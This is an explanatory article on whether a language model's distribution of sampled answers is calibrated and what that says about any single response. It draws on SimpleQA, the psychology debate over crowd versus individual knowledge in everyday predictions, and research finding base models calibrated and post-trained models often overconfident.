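# What a Calibrated Distribution of Answers Says About a Single Language Model Response

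## Calibration, repeated sampling and the single response

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions by continuing them. When one of these systems gets the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, its answers often differ. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one agreed answer each. One question asks on which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted, and the answer key gives KVOS-TV. As an invented example, suppose a model gets this question 100 times and answers KVOS-TV (A) 60 times, KOMO-TV (B) 30 times and KING-TV (C) 10 times. A user asks once and gets one of the 30 B responses, "It debuted on KOMO-TV," with no hedge or mention of another station.

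The user got a wrong answer, partly through bad luck, and can't see that the same model gives a different answer twice as often. These frequencies can be informative. For some models, on some kinds of question, answers that turn up 60% of the time are right about 60% of the time. A model with this property is *calibrated*. But calibration describes many responses to many questions, and the user has only one response to one question.

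### How one prompt gives many answers

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The loop stops when the sampler picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, to a prompt x is therefore a product:

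p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

One complete run of this loop is a *draw*. Chance affects every token, but some picks matter more than others. Once a response begins "It debuted on KOMO", the answer is settled and the remaining picks affect only the wording.

*Temperature* is a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before the sampler picks a token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% keep those values at temperature 1. At 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. Temperature 0 means, by convention, that the sampler always picks the most likely token. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, which *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive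 Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses to collect its responses, keeps only the most likely tokens up to a set total probability and rescales their probabilities. With a cut-off of 90%, it would drop the 10% token and raise the other two to 67% and 33%.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't necessarily solve the user's problem, because it may not return the most common answer. Suppose the model opens its response with "KVOS" 40% of the time and with "The", as in "The station was…", 60% of the time. After "The", it names KVOS-TV in a third of cases, KOMO-TV in half and KING-TV in a sixth. The totals are then 60% for KVOS-TV, 30% for KOMO-TV and 10% for KING-TV, as before. At temperature 0, however, the sampler takes the most likely continuation at each step, which is "The" and then KOMO-TV, so every response names the same wrong station.

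In practice, responses can still vary at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. A slightly different sum can then change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The more common source of variation is the random seed, the number that starts off the sampler's random choices. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, its service uses a random seed by default, and even a fixed seed does not guarantee the same response twice.

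Users have less control over this with the newest models than with older ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out. They cannot turn thinking off on those models either, though the model determines when to think and for how long. Reasoning also makes the probability of an answer harder to find, because many trains of thought can lead to the answer KVOS-TV, each with its own small probability. A developer who wants to know how often GPT-6 Astra would give each station has to ask the question many times and count the answers.

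### From wordings to answers

Counting needs a rule for when two responses give the same answer. "KVOS-TV", "It was KVOS" and "The series debuted on KVOS-TV in Bellingham" are three different strings of tokens, each with its own probability, and a reader would call them one answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, describe the grouping as a function B that sends every possible response to one of a list of answers. The probability of answer k is then the total probability of all the responses that B sends there:

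π(k) = sum of p(z | x) over all responses z with B(z) = k

These totals, one for each distinct answer, make up the *answer distribution*. The answer with the largest total is the *top answer*, here KVOS-TV at 60%. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) builds the same kind of distribution by clustering responses that share a meaning and adding up their likelihoods. It then computes the distribution's entropy, which measures how spread out it is. The entropy is zero when every response means the same thing, about 0.20 for a 95/5 split, and about 0.90 for a 60/30/10 split.

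When responses are grouped by meaning, differences in wording no longer count as disagreement. Without grouping, a confident model that gives the same answer in a hundred different wordings would look much like an uncertain model that gives conflicting answers.

The rule for grouping responses is a choice, and a crude rule distorts the result. Wei and colleagues grouped responses by matching strings. This takes little compute and works acceptably for one-word answers, but a strict match would count "KVOS" and "KVOS-TV" as different answers and make the model look less sure than it is. For most of their factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues had a second language model extract a short answer from each response and cluster the results. They also point out that a model may be calibrated under one grouping and not under another. A claim that a model is 60% sure therefore always depends on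 how its responses were grouped.

Researchers can't observe the answer distribution directly, so they estimate it from a finite number of draws. The fraction of draws that give a particular answer is that answer's *vote share*, which estimates its probability. If the true probability is 60%, the vote share will typically be off by about five percentage points in 100 draws and about fifteen in ten draws. More draws give a better estimate but take more computing time, so researchers settle on numbers like 50 draws per question (Nakkiran and colleagues) or 100 (Wei and colleagues).

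### What calibration means

The idea is older than computing. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace it to weather forecasting and reprint a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920, in which each row collects the days that got roughly the same forecast. The rows for forecasts between 10% and 59% hold 99 of its 123 forecasts:

| Forecast chance of rain | Number of forecasts | Times it rained | Share with rain |
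|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |

A forecaster is calibrated when the last column matches the first. This one comes close. The worst row is 40–49%, where it rained on eight days out of 15 instead of the expected seven or so, a gap that chance could easily produce. Researchers call such a comparison a reliability table, or a reliability diagram when they plot it. A single forecast is not enough to check calibration. One dry day doesn't show that an 80% forecast of rain was wrong, because the forecast allowed for dry days. Only a long run of 80% days can show that the figure was too high.

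For a language model, "the top answer was right" replaces "it rained". *Top-answer calibration* holds if, among questions where the top answer has probability p, that answer is right a fraction p of the time. To test this, an evaluator draws many responses to each of many questions, groups the questions by the vote share of the top answer, and checks each group against an answer key. Most of the literature calls this property confidence calibration. Wei and colleagues set out to measure it by putting each question to a model 100 times at temperature 1 and keeping only the most frequent answer.

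Measured calibration depends on the sampling settings and the answer key as well as on the model. Suppose that answers making up 60% of samples at temperature 1 are right 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature until they make up 78% of samples doesn't make them right more often, so the model becomes overconfident even though what it learned hasn't changed. Wei and colleagues estimate that around 3% of their benchmark has faults, such as ambiguous questions or questions with more than one correct answer, so a model that is right on 99% of some group of questions could well appear less accurate than it is.

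Top-answer calibration puts no constraint on any answer except the first. *Full calibration* is much stronger: among questions with the same answer distribution, the true answers occur with the frequencies that the distribution gives. In symbols, if s is the distribution and sᵢ the probability it gives to answer i,

P(answer i is true | the answer distribution is s) = sᵢ for every i

The definition comes from classifiers with a fixed list of labels, such as three species of iris. Open questions have no shared list of answers. For example, KOMO-TV may be an answer to one question, but it is not a candidate when the question is who won a prize. The natural reading is therefore to compare answers by rank, matching the second most frequent answer on one question with the second most frequent on the next.

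Full calibration implies top-answer calibration, but not the other way around. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and both split their draws 60/30/10 among three answers on every question.

| Answer | Share of draws | Times right, model 1 | Times right, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent (A) | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Second (B) | 30% | 30 | 5 |
| Third (C) | 10% | 10 | 5 |
| None of the three | 0% | 0 | 30 |

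Both models are perfectly calibrated on their top answers, so a test that looks only at those cannot tell them apart. Only model 1 is fully calibrated. Our KOMO-TV user received answer B, which on questions like these is right 30 times in 100 with model 1 and 5 times in 100 with model 2. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the distinction could also matter for safety, where the right action depends on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. For example, a doctor who orders a test because of a 10% chance of something lethal is relying on a probability like the one in the third row of the table.

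Full calibration is very hard to test. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to tell a perfectly calibrated predictor from one that is far off grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. Open factual questions have a great many possible answers, so researchers have good reason to test the top answer instead. But a finding that a model "is calibrated" then usually concerns only the top answer, here KVOS-TV, and doesn't establish how much to trust another answer, such as KOMO-TV.

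Calibration of either kind can also be nearly useless if the probabilities never vary. *Resolution* is how well a model's probabilities separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. If a model's top answer has a 60% share on every question and is right on 60% of them, the model has perfect top-answer calibration but no resolution.

### Per draw and per question

The question of whether calibration holds "per sample" is ambiguous because, in machine learning, "sample" can mean either one response drawn from a model or one item in a test set.

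The *per-draw* question is what a response tells a reader who cannot see the distribution behind it. The sentence "It debuted on KOMO-TV" can come, word for word, from a model that gives that answer 95% of the time or from one that gives it 30% of the time. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to put their uncertainty into words, makes this point about training. The same answer should express little doubt if the draws concentrate on it and a lot if they scatter, so a method based on one response per prompt lacks the information to set the right level of doubt. This applies both to training on example responses and to training on pairs in which one response is marked as better.

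The *per-question* issue is whether a stated probability is right for the question at hand or only on average over many. Knowing the whole distribution may not settle this. Suppose a model splits its draws 60/30/10 on each of 100 questions, 50 about television and 50 about scientific prizes. Its top answer is right on 45 of the television questions and 15 of the prize questions, or 60 out of 100, so its top-answer calibration is perfect. But 60% is far too low for television, where the top answer is right 90% of the time, and far too high for prizes, where it is right 30% of the time. Full calibration would not rule this out either. According to *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025), a classifier can satisfy even the strongest definition of calibration and still be far from the true probabilities on a particular input, because the definitions average over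 all inputs that get the same prediction. When a question has a settled answer, it is also unclear what the true probability would be, since the series either debuted on KVOS-TV or did not.

Repeated sampling helps with the per-draw question but not the per-question one. If the user who got KOMO-TV sees all 100 draws, they can tell that their answer has about a 30% share and that KVOS-TV has twice that. They still cannot tell whether this is one of the questions on which the model's most common answer is right nine times in ten or one of those on which it is right three times in ten.

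## The psychology debate over individual and crowd knowledge

A researcher can draw 100 responses from one language model, whereas psychologists usually collect one answer from each of many people. The distribution of those people's answers can be very accurate, but any one person's knowledge may not be. From 2006 on, psychologists argued over how much a single person knows when the crowd is right, using questions such as how long a cake takes to bake.

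The classic example of an accurate crowd comes from a livestock show in the west of England, where visitors guessed the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton published the results in 1907. About 800 people took part, according to *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026). Their median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.75%, while the average individual was much further off. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014) corrects some errors in Galton's figures and finds that the mean guess equals the true weight exactly. The crowd was accurate because guesses that were too high cancelled guesses that were too low, so its accuracy doesn't show that a typical visitor knew what the ox weighed.

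### Predicting a total from a part

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked students to predict a total from a part. For example, students predicted how long a cake would bake altogether if it had been in the oven for 35 minutes, and how much a film would earn in total if it had earned $10 million so far. Other questions concerned life spans, poems, film run times, terms in the US House of Representatives, the reigns of pharaohs, time on hold and marriages. Two groups, of 208 and 142 undergraduates, each covered five topics. Each student made one prediction per topic, from one of five starting values picked at random. Each topic had between 126 and 197 usable answers, or very roughly 25 to 40 for each starting value.

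The researchers compared the median answers with an ideal prediction from Bayes's rule, which combines earlier knowledge with new evidence. If t is the amount so far,

p(total | t) ∝ p(t | total) × p(total)

The last term is the *prior*, the distribution of totals in the world, such as how many cakes take 30 minutes and how many take 60. The middle term is the chance of coming across the event at exactly t. If every moment is equally likely, this chance is 1/total for totals of at least t and zero for shorter ones. This rules out totals shorter than t and gives more weight to the shorter totals that remain. The result is the *posterior*, and the ideal prediction is its median.

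The best rule for predicting depends on the shape of the prior:

| Shape of the prior | Examples | Ideal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Life spans, film run times | About the average until t gets close to it, then slightly more than t |
| Power law (many small values, a few huge ones) | Film grosses, poem lengths | A fixed multiple of t, about 1.5 for films |
| Erlang (a hump with a long tail) | Terms in Congress, reigns of pharaohs | t plus a fixed amount |

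The rule for films sensibly turns $40 million into $60 million, but applied to people, it would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112. A single rule of thumb can't work for every topic, and the students' median predictions followed the right kind of rule in each. On five topics, the medians were indistinguishable from the ideal predictions, and they were close for cakes, whose baking times follow no simple curve.

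For pharaohs, the historical distribution implies adding about 6.5 years to the reign so far, but the students added too much. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh ruled and got a median of 30 years, far too high. A prior with that median implies adding about 12.4 years, which matched the predictions well. The students seemed to know the shape of the distribution but overestimate its average. The study couldn't test the theory on two topics, because nobody knows the true distribution of time on hold and 52% of students answered that the marriage would last forever.

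Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people's implicit beliefs closely match the statistics of the world. But every point in their comparison is the median answer of a group of people who each answered once, as in Galton's competition.

### A crowd of people who remember two cases

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, took over the earlier paper's title and added a question to it: the wisdom of individuals or crowds? They asked how little each person could know if the medians were to come out the same. In their model, a person who hears the question does the following:

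1. Recall two cases, such as two cakes.
2. Discard any case smaller than the current value, since it can't be the answer.
3. Report the smaller of the cases that remain.
4. If none remain, add 30% to the current value.

To see how this can imitate Bayesian reasoning, suppose that cakes take 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 minutes, all equally often, and that the cake in question has been baking for 35. Someone who remembers a 30-minute cake and a 60-minute cake discards the first and answers 60. Someone who remembers 50 and 70 answers 50. An unlucky person who remembers two 30-minute cakes has nothing to go on and guesses 45.5. Working through all the possible pairs gives these shares:

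| Answer | Posterior of someone who knows all baking times | Share of a crowd with two memories each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 33% | 36% |
| 45.5 minutes (guess) | 0% | 4% |
| 50 minutes | 26% | 28% |
| 60 minutes | 22% | 20% |
| 70 minutes | 19% | 12% |

Both columns have a median of 50 minutes and a similar spread. Nobody in the crowd knows the distribution of baking times, yet the crowd's answers come close to those of someone who does. Taking the smaller case helps because Bayes's rule also gives more weight to shorter totals. But it only helps when people remember very few cases, because someone who remembered thousands of cakes would nearly always report a baking time barely longer than the time already elapsed.

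Mozer and colleagues simulated crowds of the same size as the real ones 100 times and compared the simulated medians with the students' medians. Their error measure is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average of the students' medians. The two-memory model had the lower error on six of the eight topics, but this result is less decisive than it sounds because some of the differences were small. For cakes, its error was 0.15, against 0.38 for the Bayesian model. For poems, the errors were 0.13 and 0.15, and for film run times both models scored about 1.

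The model predicted life spans poorly, with an error of 1.25 against 0.26. Each simulated person remembers two people, and when the man in the question is 96, hardly any of them remember someone who lived longer. The simulated crowd therefore adds 30% to his age and predicts that he will die at almost 125. Mozer and colleagues pointed out that real people know better than to predict this, and when they reduced the addition to 3% for life spans, the error fell to 0.19.

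Mozer and colleagues also checked whether the simulated people disagreed more than the real ones, which would have meant the model was wrong. This was a risk because people who each rely on two memories should disagree a lot. The researchers didn't have the spread of individual answers, so they used an estimate of how much the medians would move if someone repeated the whole experiment. The students' medians were at least as variable as the simulated ones, so the check didn't rule out the model, though it could only have ruled out a model that varied too much.

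This shows that the 2006 medians are consistent with both a crowd of experts and a crowd of people with very sparse knowledge. It doesn't show that people actually rely on two memories. Mozer and colleagues considered the model a different account from the Bayesian one because it needed only two cases per person, and said they wouldn't have done so if it had needed 20.

### Feeding a person's answers back

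Settling the matter required questioning the same people repeatedly, which Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) did in *The Wisdom of Individuals*. The two-memory model's predictions for each person depend on which two cases that person remembers. Asked about a 50-year-old, someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 will answer 70, while someone who remembers deaths at 14 and 36 has to guess. Researchers can't look up which cases a person remembers, and if they choose whichever pair fits best, the model becomes very flexible. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish had to get around this difficulty first.

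Their solution was *iterated learning*, in which each answer helps generate the next question. If a participant predicts that a cake will take 50 minutes, the next cake question gives a time picked at random between 0 and 50. Each new prediction sets the range for the next question. The two theories predict very different outcomes, regardless of which cases a person remembers.

The first case is a participant who knows the prior and answers with a random draw from the posterior. Suppose 1,000 cakes have the true mix of baking times, and a baker looks at each one at a random moment and writes down only how long it has been in the oven. The cakes at 35 minutes have a certain spread of total times, which is the posterior that Bayes's rule computes. If the participant answers each "35 minutes" note with a draw from that posterior, the answers will have the same spread as the real totals. The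 same is true for every other time, so the 1,000 answers together have the same distribution as the 1,000 cakes. Once a chain's answers follow the prior, they therefore keep following it. A chain that starts somewhere else also comes to follow the prior, because each random time carries over only part of the information in the previous answer, so the effect of the first value fades. Griffiths and Kalish had proved a general version of this in 2007.

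The argument requires people to answer with draws. Someone who always gave the best single prediction would produce a different chain. Under the 1.5 rule for films, each new starting value is on average half the previous answer, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives an answer that averages 75% of the previous one. After ten rounds, the expected answer is about 6% of the original.

Someone who remembers two cakes, which took 50 and 70 minutes, will answer 70 when told that a cake has been baking for 60. The next starting time falls anywhere between 0 and 70, and five times out of seven it will be 50 or less, which leads to the answer 50. After that, no question can give a time above 50, so the answer stays at 50 and the chain has frozen on the smaller memory. In simulations with the real distributions, 94% to 100% of chains had frozen after ten rounds for every topic except film grosses, where 77%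 had.

Lewandowsky and colleagues tested 35 people at universities in Western Australia and Louisiana. Each person worked through eight chains of 20 predictions, interleaved in random order, and each chain began at one of five starting values. The starting value stopped making a measurable difference within four rounds. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because the chains for different topics settled on different distributions. The researchers left out marriages, which differ between the two countries, and time on hold, for which they had no true distribution. For the other six topics, they compared the last ten answers in each chain with each model's predictions. The deviations below are in the units of each topic. The last column counts the people whose answers did not rise with the starting value, just as they would not in a frozen chain.

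| Topic | Deviation, Bayesian model | Deviation, two-memory model | People with no rise, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film grosses ($ million) | 34.59 | 125.15 | 1 |
| Poem lengths (lines) | 3.56 | 2.86 | 3 |
| Life spans (years) | 7.42 | 6.43 | 9 |
| Reigns of pharaohs (years) | 3.33 | 16.85 | 3 |
| Film run times (minutes) | 10.74 | 18.55 | 16 |
| Cake baking times (minutes) | 6.97 | 10.92 | 5 |
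| Mean | 11.10 | 30.13 | |

The mean deviations of 11.1 and 30.1 favour the Bayesian model, but they combine dollars, minutes and lines of verse, and film grosses account for much of the gap. Without films, the means are about 6.4 and 11.1. The two-memory model fits slightly better on poems and life spans. The deviations also pool the answers of all 35 people, a practice Mozer and colleagues had objected to.

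The last column is better evidence because it treats people one at a time. If everyone relied on two fixed memories, nearly all 35 people should have shown no rise on nearly every topic, but only a few showed no rise for films, poems, pharaohs and cakes. More people showed no rise for life spans and run times, but that is weak evidence against the Bayesian model, because its prediction also stays nearly flat until the starting value approaches the average.

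This is strong evidence against frozen chains but weaker evidence for ideal Bayesian reasoning. With a power-law prior, the prediction should rise by more than one unit for each extra unit in the starting value. People's predictions rose less steeply than that, by an average of 0.86 for films and 0.65 for poems, though the ideal figures aren't exact because the real distributions only roughly follow a power law.

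Lewandowsky and colleagues also objected to how the two-memory model had been adjusted to handle life spans, because someone who adds 3% to the age of a 96-year-old and 30% to the time a cake has been baking already knows a good deal about how the two distributions differ.

In Mozer and colleagues' two-memory model, a person recalls two cases when a question arrives. If the person could recall a different pair each time, the chain wouldn't freeze. But a person who can keep recalling new cakes must remember a lot of them, which contradicts the claim that individuals know very little. Lewandowsky and colleagues accept a version of this account. Their results fit someone who has a large store of cases, retrieves a few for each question and picks one of them at random, with more weight on the shorter ones.

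### One rule per person

A second line of evidence, from sorting objects into categories, makes individuals look less knowledgeable. Goodman, Tenenbaum, Feldman and Griffiths (2008) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people studied five examples of category A and four of category B, and then sorted seven new objects. Each object had four features with two possible values each, so it can be written as a string such as 0111. Their Bayesian model combines the predictions of many possible rules, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the examples. Its predictions accounted for 98% of the variance in the share of people who put each object in category A.

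The percentage of people who put each object in A did not show how each person's answers fit together. For example, one reasonable rule is that a 0 in the first position means A, which puts the new object 0111 in A and the new object 1101 in B. Another is that a 0 in the third position means A, which does the opposite. If half the participants use each rule, each object gets an A from 50% of people. The same would happen if everyone weighed both rules equally and answered at random, but then a quarter of the participants would put both objects in A, while nobody would do so if everyone stuck to one rule.

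The real answers looked much more like those of people who each hold one rule. A model that matched the group averages exactly but treated each person's answers as independent accounted for only 24% of the variance in the individual patterns. When Goodman and colleagues instead assumed that each person holds a single rule, drawn at random from the posterior, and occasionally slips, the model accounted for 85%.

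Their own experiment shows how firmly a person can hold to a rule. They asked 47 students to sort 128 drawings of amoeba-like creatures after a brief look at a few examples. In one session, a rule about a single feature matched 97% of the student's answers, even though it misclassified one of the five examples the student had just studied. Another one-feature rule fitted all five examples but matched only half of the answers.

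The student seems to have picked a rule once and then applied it 128 times. More questions would have revealed the rule in greater detail, but not how plausible the alternatives were. The participants in the prediction study, by contrast, kept giving new answers as the questions changed. In categorisation, the distribution of answers across people is accurate, but there is little sign that any one person knows it.

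### Later replies and tests

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, reexamined the full spread of the 2006 predictions. Answers to the same question varied about as widely as the posterior, though somewhat less for life spans. If everyone had reported the posterior median, those answers should have been much the same. Vul and colleagues took this variation as a sign that people know the distribution and answer with one or a few draws from it, and argued that deciding this way can be sensible when thinking takes time.

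The spread of answers is good evidence that people don't all give the best prediction. It can't rule out the possibility that each person has just two memories, because a crowd of such people can produce nearly the same spread, as the cake example shows. Ruling out that possibility requires evidence from individuals who answer more than once. This evidence includes the iterated-learning study and experiments in which the same person guesses the same quantity twice. Pashler, one of the critics, ran such an experiment with Vul in 2008 and also concluded that people's answers are draws from an internal distribution.

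Later work complicated the view that individuals are well informed. Lewandowsky's article for the Psychonomic Society, *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus*, describes a study in which Rachel Stephens and collaborators ran iterated learning with participants in Australia and China. Both groups did well on questions about pharaohs. Australians also did well on cakes but greatly overestimated the length of bus routes in Beijing. The Chinese participants estimated those routes more accurately, though too low, and Australians also underestimated public transport routes in their own city. Stephens and collaborators suggest that people do well when they can recall a number directly. Most passengers never count the stops, so they have to construct an estimate, which is subject to the usual biases.

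People also differ in their expectations. *Plinko* (2021) argues that researchers should measure expectations directly instead of inferring them, and uses a game to do so. Its participants began with varied expectations that clustered around a few typical shapes and stayed stable over time. A median over such a group may describe none of its members. Iterated learning can also hide these differences when a chain runs through several people. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues) shows that if the people in a chain have different priors, the outcome may reflect neither any one person's prior nor the average prior. Lewandowsky and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each chain within one person, although they then pooled the results.

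Marcus and Davis (2013) argue more broadly that the choice of tasks and models undermines claims that human thinking is close to optimal, including claims about everyday predictions. The bus route results support their argument, because a study that asked only about cakes and pharaohs would have made people's predictions look much closer to optimal.

### Three hypotheses about the individual

The debate separates three accounts of what lies behind a single answer. A person may know the distribution and report its best summary, know the distribution and report one draw from it, or know only a few instances. All three can produce roughly the same crowd median, so an accurate median doesn't help to choose between them. They differ in what else they predict:

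| What the individual does | Many people answer once | One person's answers feed back |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the distribution, reports its best summary | People with the same prior agree | Answers follow a fixed rule, and for films they shrink towards zero |
| Knows the distribution, reports one draw | Answers spread out like the posterior | Answers keep varying and come to follow the prior |
| Knows only a few fixed instances | Answers can spread out much like the posterior | Answers freeze on the smallest instance |

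For everyday quantities, the evidence favours the view that people know a good deal about the distribution and report one draw from it. The spread of answers in 2006 counts against the view that people report the best summary of the distribution, as does the fact that the film chains did not sink towards zero. Few chains froze, which counts against the view that people rely on a few fixed instances. One experiment with 35 people is not enough to settle the question, and Griffiths, whose theory was under attack, helped to run it.

 

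For categories, the evidence fits the third account better and suggests that each person holds one rule or a few. It is still unclear why the two tasks differ, but one possible reason is that people have years of experience with cakes and films, while participants in a categorisation experiment have had a few minutes with a handful of examples.

How much each person knows also remains in dispute. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that they can observe only people's answers, which result from both the prior and the way people choose an answer. Each person gave ten answers per topic after the chains had settled, too few to estimate an individual's distribution. Someone who remembers a fairly large number of cakes, and thinks of a different one each time, could give the same answers as someone who knows the whole distribution.

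## When sampled answers form a calibrated distribution

Unlike the people in the iterated-learning study, a language model can be asked the same question many times, so anyone with an answer key can check whether its answer distribution is calibrated. The main study of this kind found that models are normally calibrated when they have only learned to predict text and they answer straight away, but most products use other kinds of models.

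### Base models that answer directly

Developers first train a language model to predict text, producing a *base model*. They then turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model through *post-training*, which uses example answers or rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues tested both base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

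The researchers drew questions from four datasets: trivia from TriviaQA, hard factual questions from SimpleQA, school word problems from GSM8K and mostly competition-level mathematics from OpenMathInstruct-2. They took up to 10,000 questions from each and sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1. Five solved examples before each question set the style of the response, which was a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, reasoning followed by an answer. Combining the models, styles and datasets gave more than 650 evaluations.

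The researchers grouped the responses by meaning and compared the top answer's vote share with how often the top answer was right. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every test. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, though they got fewer questions right. A weak model can be well calibrated because calibration only requires low vote shares on the kinds of question where its top answer is often wrong.

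### Why predicting text can calibrate answers

Training a base model lowers its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that actually follows. When a question and its answer appear in the training text, the loss on the answer is −log p(answer text | question). Training does not explicitly target how often the model's sampled answers agree, such as 60% of the time on questions where it is right 60% of the time.

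Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model could easily lower this loss. Suppose that on a large set of questions, a model gives its top answer 70% of the time and that answer is right 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.64 and rescale, which would bring that answer's share down to 60%. This would lower the loss by an average of about 0.023 per question. The model wouldn't have to learn anything new about television or chemistry, because the same correction applies to every question where the top answer's share is 70%.

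Their equivalence theorem makes this exact. Call the top answer's probability c. A correction is any function τ that assigns each value of c a number between −1 and 1. To apply it, multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by e^τ(c) and rescale. The theorem states that a model has perfect top-answer calibration if and only if no correction of this form lowers its average loss. The key step in the proof is the slope of the loss as someone starts to apply a correction:

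slope = average over questions of τ(c) × (c − r)

The variable r is 1 if the top answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is calibrated, r averages c over the questions whose top answer has probability c, so the slope is zero for every τ. Because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), a zero slope means that no correction can lower it. If the model is miscalibrated, some τ makes the slope negative, and a small step in that direction lowers the loss. The theorem holds for any model, any set of questions and any rule for grouping responses.

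It doesn't show that real training finds these corrections. Nakkiran and colleagues instead assume that training removes any error the model could easily learn to correct. They cite a weaker theorem by Błasiok and colleagues, who proved roughly that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, those corrections can't improve the best network among slightly larger ones, though real training may not find that network.

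The argument also holds only if the corrections are easy to learn, which isn't obvious for a model that writes one token at a time. In the earlier example, the model opens with "KVOS" 40% of the time and with "The" 60% of the time. After "The", it names KVOS-TV in a third of cases, so it gives that answer 60% of the time overall. If the right total is 50%, the model has to open with "KVOS" 33% of the time and name KVOS-TV after "The" in a quarter of cases. To get the 33% right, it has to predict, before writing anything, how likely each opening is to lead to KVOS-TV.

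Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these forecasts are available at every step, a small extra circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities. The forecasts are only about what the model will answer, so making them doesn't require knowing which answer is right. The proof shows that a network could represent the correction compactly, but not that training would find it.

| Step in the argument | Status |
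|---|---|
| A model has perfect top-answer calibration exactly when no correction of this form lowers its loss | Proved |
| Training removes errors that are easy to learn to correct | Assumed, with support from a weaker theorem |
| The corrections are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer distribution from the question | Conjectured, with a proof that they are then easy to represent |

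This argument gives no reason to expect full calibration, because the corrections it requires can depend on the whole answer distribution instead of one number. There are far too many such corrections for a model to learn them all.

The argument also applies only to questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't be surprised if it failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

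### Testing the explanation with an adapter

If the explanation is right, a base model should be calibrated wherever it can predict its own answers from the question alone. Researchers don't need the correct answers to find out where it can do this. Nakkiran and colleagues added an *adapter*, a small set of extra trainable weights, to a base model. They asked the original model each GSM8K question 50 times, reduced each response to its final answer, and trained the adapted model to produce those answers immediately.

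Suppose the original model reasons its way to 72 in 30 of 50 draws and to 96 in the other 20. The adapted model should then answer 72 with 60% probability, without reasoning first, even if the correct answer is 70. The researchers held out 2,000 questions from training and measured how far the adapted model's predictions on them were from the original model's answers.

They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models in each of the three response styles. The original model was well calibrated where the adapted model predicted the answers well. Predictions and calibration were both poor when the models reasoned before answering, and when the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, wrote full sentences.

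Fifteen cases from one model family and one dataset aren't many. Most of the pattern is also the contrast between reasoning and answering directly, and reasoning could affect calibration for other reasons. The smallest model is more informative because it lost its calibration without any reasoning, in a case where the adapter did badly. This is only one case, but it matches the theory's prediction and qualifies the finding that size makes no difference.

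### What post-training changes

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third version was badly miscalibrated. It had been trained further with *direct preference optimization*, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely.

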